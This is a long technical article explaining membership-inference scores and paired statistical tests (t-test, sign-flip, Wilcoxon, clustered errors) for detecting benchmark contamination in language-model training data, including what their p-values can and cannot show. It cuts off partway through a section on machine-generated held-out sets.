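# Paired per-document tests for dataset contamination: what their p-values can and cannot establish

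## The question, the scores and the statistical terms

Large language models learn from very large collections of text, mostly from the web, and their developers seldom publish what those collections contain. The text may include questions from public benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. A model trained on these questions can answer some of them from memory, so its results overstate its ability. Researchers call this contamination, and it is not rare. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, estimates that 24% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, appear word for word in the training data of the open model OLMo 2, compared with 1% for its predecessor, OLMo 1.

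That estimate was possible because the OLMo training data is public, which is unusual. Suppose an auditor has 500 benchmark questions and a model with undisclosed training data. The auditor can give the model any text and see the probability it assigns to each successive piece, but has no other evidence. The auditor must use these probabilities to decide whether the developer trained the model on the 500 questions.

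The questions under suspicion form the suspect set. A document is a member if it was in the training data and a non-member otherwise. The auditor computes a membership score for each question, subtracts the score of a matched item, and tests whether the average of the 500 differences is larger than expected by chance.

### From token probabilities to a score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The auditor already has the text, so they use the probability of the token that actually comes next, written $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$.

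If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.01, the probability of the whole text is their product, 0.001. Over hundreds of tokens such products become too small to work with easily, so practitioners add logarithms instead. The natural logarithms here are −0.69, −1.39, −0.22 and −4.61, and their mean is −1.73. The model's loss on the text is this mean with the sign reversed, 1.73 nats per token, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. A difference in nats corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. Nik Khah (2026) notes in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* that a gap of 0.4 nats per token means that one text's tokens are, on average, about 1.5 times as probable as the other's.

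Training adjusts the model to lower its loss on the training text. The simplest membership score is therefore the mean log-probability, which is the loss with its sign reversed:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Members should score higher. Published formulas often use the opposite sign, with lower values suggesting membership, so the sign needs checking before results are compared. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, 5.6 in the example. Training should lower it, and it ranks documents exactly as loss does.

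Both measures have a weakness, because a model assigns easy text a high probability whether or not it has seen the text before. The remaining scores are meant to correct for the text's difficulty.

The zlib ratio is the model's loss on a text divided by the text's size after compression with zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition; other versions use perplexity instead of loss. The compressed size is a rough gauge of difficulty, since repetitive text compresses well and is also easy to predict. Training on a text lowers the loss but doesn't change the compressed size, so the ratio should fall for members.

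Min-K% looks only at the hardest tokens. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, reasoned that an unseen text is likely to contain a few words the model thought very improbable, and that a text from the training data is less likely to. Their score is the mean log-probability of the K% least probable tokens:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x_t\in S}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

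where $S$ is the set of those tokens. With K at 25, the four-token example scores −4.61, the value of its single worst token. Shi and colleagues tried five values of K on one model and settled on 20. Training should raise the score by making the worst surprises milder.

Min-K%++, from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, first puts each token's log-probability on a scale set by the alternatives at that position:

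$$z_t=\frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the expected log-probability of the next token when that token is drawn from the model's own predictions, and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of that log-probability. The score is the mean of the lowest K% of the $z_t$. It is measured in standard deviations, so a difference in Min-K%++ scores cannot be read in nats.

The scaling makes $z_t$ depend on how probability is spread over the other tokens. Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens and the actual next token has probability 0.2. If the other nine share the rest equally, the actual token is the most likely one, and $z_t$ is 2.0. If one other token has probability 0.7 and the remaining eight share 0.1, $z_t$ is about −0.5. Loss and Min-K% treat the two positions alike. Zhang and colleagues argue that training should raise $z_t$ because it tends to turn training examples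 into local peaks of the model's distribution. They derive this for continuous data and extend it to tokens by analogy, so the case for using the score on text is mainly empirical.

Another option is to subtract the loss of a reference model, which is a second model that did not train on the suspect set. This loss is a direct estimate of how hard the text is.

### Why one document is not enough

Researchers usually grade a membership score by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In early results, Min-K% averaged an AUC of 0.72 across five models on WikiMIA, a benchmark built by Shi and colleagues. Its members are Wikipedia pages on events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages on events after January 2023.

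But old and new pages differ in more than membership. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a classifier only on which words a page contained, without querying a language model. With the threshold set to flag 5% of non-members wrongly, it identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members, compared with 43.2% for Min-K%++, the best published score. A crude rule based on dates in the text identified 52.3%. On all eight published evaluation sets they examined, some method that didn't query a language model beat the best reported attack. The margin was tiny (2.7% against 2.5%, at a 1% false-positive rate) on the set with the narrowest date gap, which compared one month of research papers with the next.

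Das and colleagues' result doesn't settle whether the scores detect membership, but it does mean that a high AUC on a date-split benchmark is no evidence that they do. Despite this criticism, *Gap-K%* (2026), which introduces another score, still reports results on WikiMIA, a date-split benchmark, alongside a benchmark designed to keep differences between member and non-member texts small.

When members and non-members come from the same source and period, the scores lose most of their apparent success. Duan and colleagues tested five scores on Pythia, a family of open models, using the training and test portions of the models' own public corpus. Outside computer code, no score passed 0.6 in any domain. For the largest model, on Wikipedia text, loss reached 0.516 and Min-K% 0.517. Duan and colleagues attributed these results partly to scale, since the model is trained on a vast corpus for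 about one pass, and partly to overlap between the two sets. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word runs in the "unseen" Wikipedia samples also occurred in the training data. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, found similar results on a newer set that pairs versions of Wikipedia articles, where loss scored 0.457 and Min-K%++ 0.506. Their own method, which further trains the model to reconstruct each candidate text, reached 0.606.

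Better scores may not solve the problem. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks, which learns how the loss on each document differs between models that have trained on it and models that have not. They used 128 reference models per attack, far more than an ordinary auditor could train. The AUC stayed below 0.7 against models of up to a billion parameters that had made a single pass over their data.

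Repetition changes the picture. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted benchmark questions into a training corpus at random, some of them many times and some not at all, so that nothing but exposure separated the groups. For MMLU questions and their largest model, with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training text, the AUCs were:

| Copies in the training data | Loss | Min-K%++ |
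|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

An auditor should worry most about the top row, because a benchmark may have entered the corpus only once. Adding other training text also weakens the trace. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Perturb Your Data*, continued training a small Pythia model on Wikipedia text mixed with other material. The AUC of Min-K%++ on the Wikipedia text was 0.85 with 500 million tokens of other material and 0.55 with 5 billion.

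Documents differ from one another in difficulty far more than one exposure changes them. Nik Khah looked up how often each of 747 sentences from six novels occurred in the training data of two model families, then checked whether the family trained on a sentence more often also predicted it better. It did, but only slightly, with exposure accounting for under 1% of the variation in the loss difference. In a related sample, 13 sentences with no exact copy in the corpus had a median loss of 3.64 nats per token, against 4.23 for the sentences that were in it. A rule that called low-loss sentences members would have ranked these two groups in the wrong order. The first group had only 13 sentences, and the corpus contained other printings of their source books, but the result is a reason to be cautious about reading a single score.

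The auditor wants to know how a question's score differs from the score it would have had if the developer had left the question out of the training data. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) defines memorisation as this difference. Only one of the two scores exists for a given model and document. The paper estimates the other for groups of documents, using an average over comparable unseen text.

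Averaging also reduces the noise. If members' and non-members' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC of 0.53 for loss corresponds to a shift of about 0.10 standard deviations, and the 0.58 for Min-K%++ to about 0.29. Both shifts are too small to judge a single question. But the difference between the average of 500 members and the average of 500 non-members varies by chance by only about 0.063 standard deviations, so the shift in loss is 1.6 times the noise and the shift in Min-K%++ about 4.5 times. This is why *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works on language models only when the tester has many documents, and why *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) moved from testing single texts to testing whole datasets.

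Pooling reduces random variation but not systematic differences. If the 500 suspect questions are slightly older or plainer in style than the documents they are compared with, averaging preserves that difference just as it preserves any trace of training, and a larger sample makes the difference more statistically significant.

### The statistical terms

To run a test, the auditor assumes a null hypothesis, usually that the average paired difference is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. A p-value of 0.03 means that, if the true average were zero, about 3 audits in 100 would produce a difference at least this large by chance. It does not mean there is a 3% probability that the developer left the questions out.

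The significance level is a cut-off, commonly 0.05, that the auditor sets before running the test. A result is significant if its p-value is below that cut-off. A one-sided test counts a result as extreme only if it lies in the direction that training would produce, here a positive average, while a two-sided test counts extreme results in either direction.

Power is the probability that the test reaches significance when a real effect of a stated size is present. It can vary widely between scores. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the MMLU figures imply a power of roughly 50% for loss and over 99% for Min-K%++ in a one-sided test at 0.05 with 500 members seen once and 500 non-members.

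Two mistakes matter in practice. A false accusation is concluding that a developer used a dataset when it did not, and a false exclusion is concluding that a developer did not use a dataset when it did. Neither is quite the same as a statistical error. The significance level limits how often a test rejects a true null hypothesis. If the suspect questions are simply easier than their matches, the null hypothesis is false even though nobody trained on them, so a significance level of 0.05 does not limit the false accusations that result. A non-significant result becomes an exclusion only when someone reports it as showing that the developer did not use the dataset. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* that when earlier tests fail to detect membership, this is not in itself evidence of non-membership.

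"The average difference is zero" is a claim about scores, while "the dataset was not used" is a claim about what a developer did, and either can be true without the other. A date gap can produce a difference without any training on the dataset. Training can also leave an average difference too small to detect. Lesci and colleagues could no longer detect an effect for many groups of training text by the end of the first pass over the corpus. They interpreted this as forgetting, although with about 100 sampled sequences per group they could also have missed a small effect. A p-value bears directly only on the claim about scores. Inferring from it whether the dataset was used also requires a suitable choice of what to compare each document with, and evidence of how much training would have changed the scores.

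## Computing a paired test on a small example

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor takes eight suspect documents, computes the mean log-probability of each under the model, and subtracts the mean log-probability of its match. The paired differences, in nats per token, are:

| Document | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

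A positive difference means that the model gave the suspect document's tokens higher probabilities, on average, than those of its match.

Real effects can be this small. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and inserted one document from each of several thousand matched pairs, using a coin flip to choose which one. Across 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once, the mean difference was 0.0221 nats per token and the standard deviation was 0.0309. These figures were calculated after subtracting each document's score under an almost identical model trained without the insertions, and the scores are much noisier without that subtraction.

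### The paired t-test

The t-statistic is the mean difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much the mean would vary by chance from one sample of documents to another:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the mean of the differences, $s_d$ is their standard deviation and $n$ is the number of differences. The eight differences add up to 0.16, so the mean is 0.02. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 0.0028. Dividing by 7, one fewer than the number of documents, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.02. The standard error is 0.02/√8, or 0.0071, and t is 2.83.

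The auditor compares this value with the t-distribution for 7 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of differences. This distribution is wider than the normal because eight values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the true mean were zero, t would be 2.83 or more about 1.3% of the time, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.013 and the two-sided p-value is twice that.

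A 95% confidence interval for the mean extends 2.365 standard errors on either side of 0.02, from about 0.003 to 0.037. This corresponds to the suspect documents' tokens being between 0.3% and 3.7% more probable than those of their matches. The interval is always worth reporting with the p-value because it gives the size of the effect and its uncertainty.

The standardised paired effect, $d_z$, is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, and t is $d_z$ multiplied by √n. $d_z$ is 1.0 in the example and was 0.71 for Banaei and colleagues. Eight pairs with the same mean and standard deviation as Banaei and colleagues' data would give a t of 2.0 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.04.

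### What pairing gains

Suppose the raw scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 among both the suspect documents and their matches. An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared the group averages would find the same mean difference of 0.02, but the standard error would be 0.5 × √(2/8), or 0.25. This would give a t of 0.08 and a p-value of about 0.47. To reach a t of 2.83 without pairing, the auditor would need 10,000 documents in each group.

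Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula. Miller compares two models on the same questions, but the algebra is the same for one model on two matched texts. If $A$ is the suspect document's score and $B$ that of its match, the variance of the mean difference is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{n}$$

The covariance is large when hard suspect documents have hard matches. An unpaired test omits the covariance, so it keeps all the variation in difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing, combined with averaging over repeated answers, lets researchers detect model differences several times smaller than they otherwise could. In *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025), removing the pairing from the contamination test raised its p-values at least a hundredfold on all four benchmarks.

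The gain from pairing depends on how strongly the two scores in a pair are correlated. The raw scores in the example would need a correlation of 0.9992 for their differences to have a standard deviation of 0.02. Scores from two separate documents that share only a topic and a length will not be that strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the differences would have a standard deviation of 0.5 and t would be 0.11, hardly better than the unpaired result.

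### Flipping signs and ranking

The sign-flip test needs no t-distribution. Suppose a coin flip had decided which document in each pair went into the training data. If training had no effect, the opposite flip would have swapped the labels without changing the scores, so a difference of +0.03 would have become −0.03. With eight pairs, there are 256 possible patterns of signs. The auditor computes the mean difference for each pattern and counts how many means are at least as large as the observed one.

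The observed total is 0.16, and the differences would add up to 0.18 if all the nonzero ones were positive. A sign pattern therefore gives a total of at least 0.16 only if every nonzero difference is positive or just one of the two differences of size 0.01 is negative, which makes three patterns. The zero difference can take either sign without changing the total, so the count doubles to six. The one-sided p-value is 6/256, or about 0.023.

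With eight documents and no zeros, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/256, however large the effect. With many documents there are too many sign patterns to list, so the auditor samples them at random. The observed pattern must count as one of the sample, or the p-value could come out as zero. Shihab, Akter and Sharma do this in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), using a related test that shuffles documents between two groups. They draw 199 shuffles, count those at least as extreme as the observed result, add one, and divide by 200. Banaei and colleagues drew 100,000 sign patterns and none reached their observed mean, so they could report only that p was below 0.00001.

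The two tests rest on different assumptions. The t-test requires the mean difference to be approximately normal over repeated samples. *PaCoST* (Zhang, Lin and Wan, 2024) assumes that each individual difference is normal. This is stricter than necessary with hundreds of independent documents, because the mean difference tends to be close to normal even when the individual differences aren't. With eight documents, the distribution of the individual differences matters.

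The sign-flip test is exact, whatever the distribution of the differences, if a coin flip assigned membership, as it did for Banaei and colleagues. Most existing benchmarks had no such random assignment, so the auditor must assume that the differences would be symmetric around zero without any training effect. Neither test corrects for matches that are inherently harder than the suspect documents.

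In the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the auditor drops the zero difference, ranks the other seven by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. The only negative difference, −0.01, ties with +0.01 for the two lowest ranks, so it receives 1.5. Of the 128 ways to assign signs to seven ranks, three give a negative total of 1.5 or less, so the p-value is 3/128, again 0.023. Some software switches to a normal approximation when there are ties, which here gives a p-value between 0.017 and 0.021. The test also requires the differences to be symmetric under the null hypothesis. Even a very large difference can only receive the top rank, so the result describes the typical document better than it describes the mean difference.

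### Outliers and clipping

One odd document can dominate a t-test. Suppose the seventh difference were 0.45 instead of 0.05, perhaps because its match contained a garbled table. One remedy is clipping, which replaces any value beyond a chosen limit with that limit. The last row shows the result of clipping the outlier to the next-largest value, 0.04.

| Data | Mean | t-test p | Sign-flip p | Wilcoxon p |
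|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Seventh difference 0.45 | 0.070 | 0.12 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Outlier clipped to 0.04 | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

The outlier more than triples the mean, but it increases the standard deviation by an even larger factor, so the t-test result is no longer significant. Clipping makes it significant again. The other two tests give the same result throughout.

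Clipping can also reverse a conclusion. If the third difference were instead −0.41, the mean would be −0.03, which is no evidence of training. Clipping that value to the next-lowest, 0.00, would change the mean to +0.021 and the p-value to about 0.006. Clipping would be right only if the −0.41 came from a scoring error, which the auditor cannot determine from the calculation alone.

After clipping, the test concerns the mean of the clipped differences, which can differ from the original mean. If the differences are symmetric, clipping both ends equally does not change the true mean, but clipping only one end does. With 500 normally distributed differences whose true mean is zero, clipping only the lowest 5% raises the false-positive rate of a one-sided test from 5% to about 12%. Clipping can also hide a real effect. If ten of 500 benchmark questions appeared many times in the training data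 and the rest never did, those ten may have the largest differences, and clipping 2.5% at each end would remove most of the evidence.

Rastogi and colleagues clip the top 5% of outliers before their paired t-test, while Maini and colleagues remove the highest and lowest 2.5% of values before their final test, which compares two groups of documents. When Maini and colleagues also tried clipping earlier, while fitting a model that combines many membership scores, they found false positives on some datasets, which they attribute partly to distorted correlations between the scores. A paired test on a single score has no such fitting step, so this result is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that clipping fails there. An auditor who clips should fix the rule before seeing the differences, treat both ends alike, and report the unclipped result as well.

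### Documents that are not independent

All these tests treat the differences as independent. Suppose the auditor cuts each of the eight documents into four chunks, and every chunk has the same difference as its parent document. The mean is still 0.02, but n is now 32, t is 5.95 and the p-value is about 0.0000007. The confidence interval shrinks to between 0.013 and 0.027. The chunks add no new information, because they only count each document four times.

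The simplest remedy is to average the chunks and return to one difference per document. If the auditor wants to keep the chunks, a clustered standard error allows for their dependence. Miller's version for paired differences is equivalent to

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^{2}}$$

where $c$ runs over the clusters, here the documents. The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring, so deviations that the chunks share reinforce one another. For the 32 chunks it gives 0.0066, close to the original 0.0071 and about twice the 0.0034 from the naive calculation. The remaining gap is a small-sample correction: multiplying by √(8/7) gives 0.0071 exactly.

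Whole documents can depend on one another in the same way. Benchmark questions may come from the same exam paper, textbook or web page, or ask about the same passage. A developer's web crawl often picks up all the questions on a page or none of them. Miller reports that on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error of a model's score was about three times the naive one. That makes DROP about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. For another reading benchmark, RACE-H, the ratio was 1.1. These ratios are for raw scores. The ratio for a paired test depends on how strongly the *differences* are correlated within a source, and good matching may remove part of what the questions share.

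Ignoring dependence makes false accusations more likely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a paper on measuring changes in model behaviour, cites Messing (2026) as finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. In a one-sided test with a large sample, errors of that size would raise the false-positive rate from the nominal 5% to between 16% and 26%.

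Near-duplicates are harder to spot because they may carry different source labels. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, find them with MinHash, a fast way to estimate how many short sequences, here five tokens long, two texts share. They then group texts whose overlap exceeds a threshold. An auditor can do the same to the suspect set and treat each group as one cluster. For the sample size, Shihab and colleagues count groups of related items, never near-duplicates or repeated answers to the same item.

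The bootstrap is another way to account for the clusters. The auditor draws eight documents at random with replacement from the original eight and keeps all four chunks of each document drawn. The spread of the means over thousands of draws estimates the standard error, here again at about 0.0066. Drawing individual chunks instead would halve this estimate and repeat the original mistake. With so few documents, even the correct bootstrap gives an interval that is slightly too narrow.

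*On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) recommends flipping the signs of whole clusters when there are few of them, conventionally fewer than forty, because clustered standard errors are then unreliable. If the four chunks of each document always flip together, the invented example again gives a p-value of 6/256. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least six clusters, because five allow only 32 sign patterns and the smallest possible p-value is then 2/32, or 0.063. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) adds that the clusters' errors should be independent of one another and symmetric around zero, and that no cluster should dominate, as one would if half the questions in the suspect set came from a single website.

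Choosing the level of clustering takes judgement. Grouping by page is too fine if all the pages come from one publisher with a uniform style. *A Modified Randomization Test for the Level of Clustering* (2021) offers a check for dependence remaining between the chosen clusters. The paper recommends it for testing a level the researcher has already chosen, not for picking one. For the calculations, *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons of scores on individual items.

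Scoring more tokens per document is no substitute for testing more documents either. Banaei and colleagues estimated that random variation between tokens accounted for only 17% of the variance of their paired differences. Most of the rest came from variation between documents, which scoring more of each text cannot reduce.

### Checking the test on unused data

When the null hypothesis is true and the assumptions hold, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% fall below 0.05 and half fall below 0.5. (A sign-flip test on few documents can produce only certain p-values, so the spread is slightly less even.) An auditor can therefore check the method by running the whole procedure, including the matching and clipping, on many datasets that the model certainly did not train on. If too many of the resulting p-values are small, the test produces false positives more often than its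 significance level allows. If too many are large, the test is conservative and will miss some datasets that the model did train on.

Shihab and colleagues made this check for six combinations of model and text source. At a nominal level of 5%, their test had false positive rates between 0.9% and 4.5%, so it was valid but somewhat conservative.

Maini and colleagues compared pairs of unused sets from the Pile, the public corpus behind the Pythia models, and report p-values above 0.5 in every case. They present this as a lack of false positives, which it is. But the Pile has 20 subsets, and if the p-values were independent and evenly spread, the chance that all 20 would exceed 0.5 is about one in a million. Their method of combining results probably explains the pattern. They repeat the test on ten random splits and compute

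$$p=1-\prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i)$$

Ten splits that each gave a p-value of 0.07 would combine to 0.52. This protects developers from false accusations, but it also makes a large combined p-value weak evidence that a dataset was not used.

*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), which compares real text with machine-written continuations, lists p-values for seven unused subsets of the Pile: 0.99, 1.00, 0.74, 1.00, 0.09, 0.33 and 0.11. Three of the seven are 0.99 or higher, which is too many if the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test measures whether membership scores help a classifier tell the two kinds of text apart. In those three cases, adding the scores made the classifier worse, which pushes a one-sided p-value towards 1. The 0.09 would count as a detection at the threshold of 0.1 that Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) later used for the same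 method in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*. With 2,000 documents per set, the method wrongly flagged the unused part of the Pile's Hacker News subset for all four Pythia models they tested, and missed the part that the models had trained on.

A few high p-values on unseen data don't establish that a test is calibrated. Rastogi and colleagues report twelve p-values for data that their models had not seen, ranging from 0.07 to 0.73. A test with a false-positive rate of 15% would still produce twelve independent results above 0.05 about one time in seven. With 200 datasets the model had not seen, an auditor could estimate a false-positive rate of 5% to within about 3 percentage points. Even a calibrated test will produce some false positives if auditors apply it to many models.

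The unused data must also resemble the data in the real audit. A placebo test can ensure this by keeping the same documents and matches but using a model that trained on neither. Banaei and colleagues ran one on a group of pairs in which the inserted document was extracted from LaTeX source files and its partner from a PDF. Their control model, which had not trained on the inserted documents, separated the two formats with an AUC of 0.84. They concluded that they could not interpret the group's original result as evidence of membership.

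Near-duplicates can raise a test's false-positive rate far above the rate it was calibrated to. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a Pythia model on news articles and set their test to flag 1% of unused articles that had no near-duplicates in the training data. The same test flagged 99.7% of unused articles that did have near-duplicates there. If one unused article in ten had such a near-duplicate, the overall false-positive rate would be about 11% rather than 1%.

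## Comparing suspect documents with held-out documents

An auditor who has documents that the model cannot have seen, such as an author's unpublished drafts of a published book, can compare the suspect documents with those. Maini and colleagues based their 2024 test, LLM Dataset Inference, on this idea. Later methods either copy its structure or are meant to work without held-out documents.

### LLM Dataset Inference step by step

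The auditor starts with a suspect set and a held-out set, and divides each at random into an A split and a B split.

The auditor uses the A splits to find out which membership scores are useful. For each document, the auditor computes 52 scores, including loss, Min-K%, the zlib ratio, comparisons with four reference models, and the effect on the loss of adding typos or swapping in synonyms. Maini and colleagues use so many because no single score worked on every kind of text. One score based on altering the text had an AUC of 0.70 on philosophy papers but 0.32, worse than guessing, on medical abstracts.

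The auditor then fits a linear regression that uses the 52 scores to predict a document's label, which is 0 for suspect documents and 1 for held-out ones. The fitted weights combine each document's 52 scores into one.

The test uses the B splits, with up to 1,000 documents from each set. The auditor applies the weights to these new documents and runs a one-sided t-test of whether the suspect documents have the lower mean. A p-value below 0.1 counts as a detection, a looser cut-off than the usual 0.05. Maini and colleagues repeat the whole procedure for ten random divisions and combine the p-values with the formula given earlier.

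The separate B split is essential. Suppose the 52 scores were random and unrelated to one another or to the labels. With 1,000 documents on each side, an ordinary regression would still find weights that happened to separate the two groups. A t-test on the same documents would give a t of about 7, but the separation would disappear on new documents.

This is a two-sample test. No suspect document has a partner, and the statistic is

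$$t=\frac{\bar x_{\text{held-out}}-\bar x_{\text{suspect}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{held-out}}^2/n_{\text{held-out}}+s_{\text{suspect}}^2/n_{\text{suspect}}}}$$

If each suspect document had a held-out partner of the same topic, length and source, the auditor could use the paired test instead. With a correlation of 0.5 between partners' scores, 1,000 pairs would give the same precision as 2,000 unmatched documents in each set. The auditor would have to keep partners together when making the A and B splits.

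In the original experiments, Maini and colleagues compared the training and held-out portions of 20 subsets of the Pile, using the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and 1,000 documents from each portion. The p-value was below 0.001 for 19 subsets and 0.01 for the other, a collection of medical papers. For more than half of the subsets, about 100 documents were enough. To check for false positives, they split the held-out portion of each subset into random halves and compared them, which gave the p-values above 0.5 described earlier. Such halves differ only by chance, so this check could reveal whether the test misjudges chance variation, but not how it behaves when the suspect and held-out sets differ for some reason other than training.

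### Why more documents make the problem worse

LLM Dataset Inference (Maini et al.) assumes that the suspect and held-out sets differ only in whether the model was trained on them. It requires both sets to come from the same distribution and the owner to have kept the held-out set private.

Suppose that training raises the mean membership score of the suspect documents by $\delta$, and that some other difference between the sets, such as plainer wording, raises it by $b$. The auditor sees only the sum. If nobody trained on the suspect set, $\delta$ is zero, and the expected t in a paired test is approximately

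$$\frac{b}{s/\sqrt n}=\frac{b}{s}\sqrt n$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. More documents shrink the standard error but leave $b$ where it was. If $b/s$ is 0.1 and there are 1,000 documents, the expected t is 3.2, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.0008. In a two-sample test with 1,000 documents in each set, where $s$ is the standard deviation within a set, the standard error is larger by a factor of √2. The expected t is then 2.2 and the corresponding p-value is 0.013.

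The table gives the probability of a false accusation at the 0.1 threshold when $b/s$ is 0.1. Without the bias, every percentage would be 10%.

| Pairs, or documents per set | Paired: expected t | Paired: false accusation | Two-sample: expected t | Two-sample: false accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 39% | 0.7 | 28% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 83% | 1.6 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 97% | 2.2 | 83% |
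| 5,000 | 7.1 | over 99% | 5.0 | over 99% |

A stricter threshold only raises the number of documents at which false accusations become common. At a threshold of 0.001, a two-sample test with 5,000 documents in each set would still produce a false accusation 97% of the time. Pairing alone doesn't help either, because it reduces $s$, and the ratio $b/s$ goes up unless the matching also reduces $b$.

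A two-sample bias of 0.1 standard deviations is about as large as the shift in loss that Wei and colleagues found for MMLU questions the model had trained on once. The size of a difference therefore isn't enough to tell whether it came from training or from the choice of documents.

With a single score fixed in advance, bias can raise or lower the p-value. If the suspect documents are harder to predict than the held-out ones, the bias hides a training effect instead of imitating one. LLM Dataset Inference loses this protection because its regression can give a score a negative weight. Any difference that appears in both the A and B splits therefore tends to lower the p-value, even if it is the opposite of what training would produce.

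Real differences are often much larger than 0.1 standard deviations. In their criticism of Min-K% in the same paper, Maini and colleagues used Wikipedia text from the Pile's held-out portion as the suspect set and compared it with Wikipedia pages written after 2023. Pythia had trained on neither, but Min-K% separated them with an AUC of about 0.7. In a two-sample test with 1,000 documents in each set, a shift of that size would give a t of about 17. Differences in subject can produce even larger shifts. *WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark for detecting data used in the later stages of training, compares groups of texts that the model had not trained on. Membership scores separated mathematics from coding tasks with an AUC of 0.88, from instruction-following tasks with 0.93, and from question answering with 0.95.

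### One author's blog posts

In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues tested whether held-out documents from the same author are a safe choice. They used 1,400 posts by one blogger, all written after the release of the Pile. They shuffled the posts, divided them into three groups, and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on one group for a single pass. They then ran LLM Dataset Inference with the second group as the suspect set and the third as the held-out set. The model had trained on neither, so a correct test would not flag the suspect set.

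The test was positive for training every time, with a p-value of 0.002 for five text sequences per post and below 0.001 for 10 to 25. A classifier given only the text could barely tell the groups apart, with AUCs between 0.520 and 0.586.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the false positives to a distribution shift, since each post has its own topic and vocabulary. But they assigned the posts at random, so the groups did not differ systematically the way old and new Wikipedia pages do. The t-test treats sequences from the same post as independent documents, and their dependence is probably part of the explanation. If sequences from the same post also fall into both the A and B splits, the regression can learn the peculiarities of particular posts and then be tested on the same posts. This would explain why taking more sequences from each post made the result worse.

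An auditor can deal with dependence by keeping each post within one split and using one value per post, and more posts would then help. Neither step would correct a real difference between the two sets.

### Writing the held-out set by machine

Most dataset owners have no suitable unpublished text. Some newer tests need less information from the model but still require such text. For example, *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need token probabilities, but it still compares the suspect set with documents known to be unused.

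Zhao and colleagues propose generating the held-out set instead. In their method, post-hoc dataset inference, the auditor cuts the suspect documents into sequences of at most 64 tokens, shuffles the sequences, and divides them into two groups. The auditor fine-tunes a language model (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters in their paper) on the first group, then splits each sequence in the second group into a beginning and an ending. The fine-tuned model writes a new ending for each beginning. The real endings become the suspect set and the synthetic endings become the held-out set, so each real ending can be paired with a synthetic one that continues the same text.

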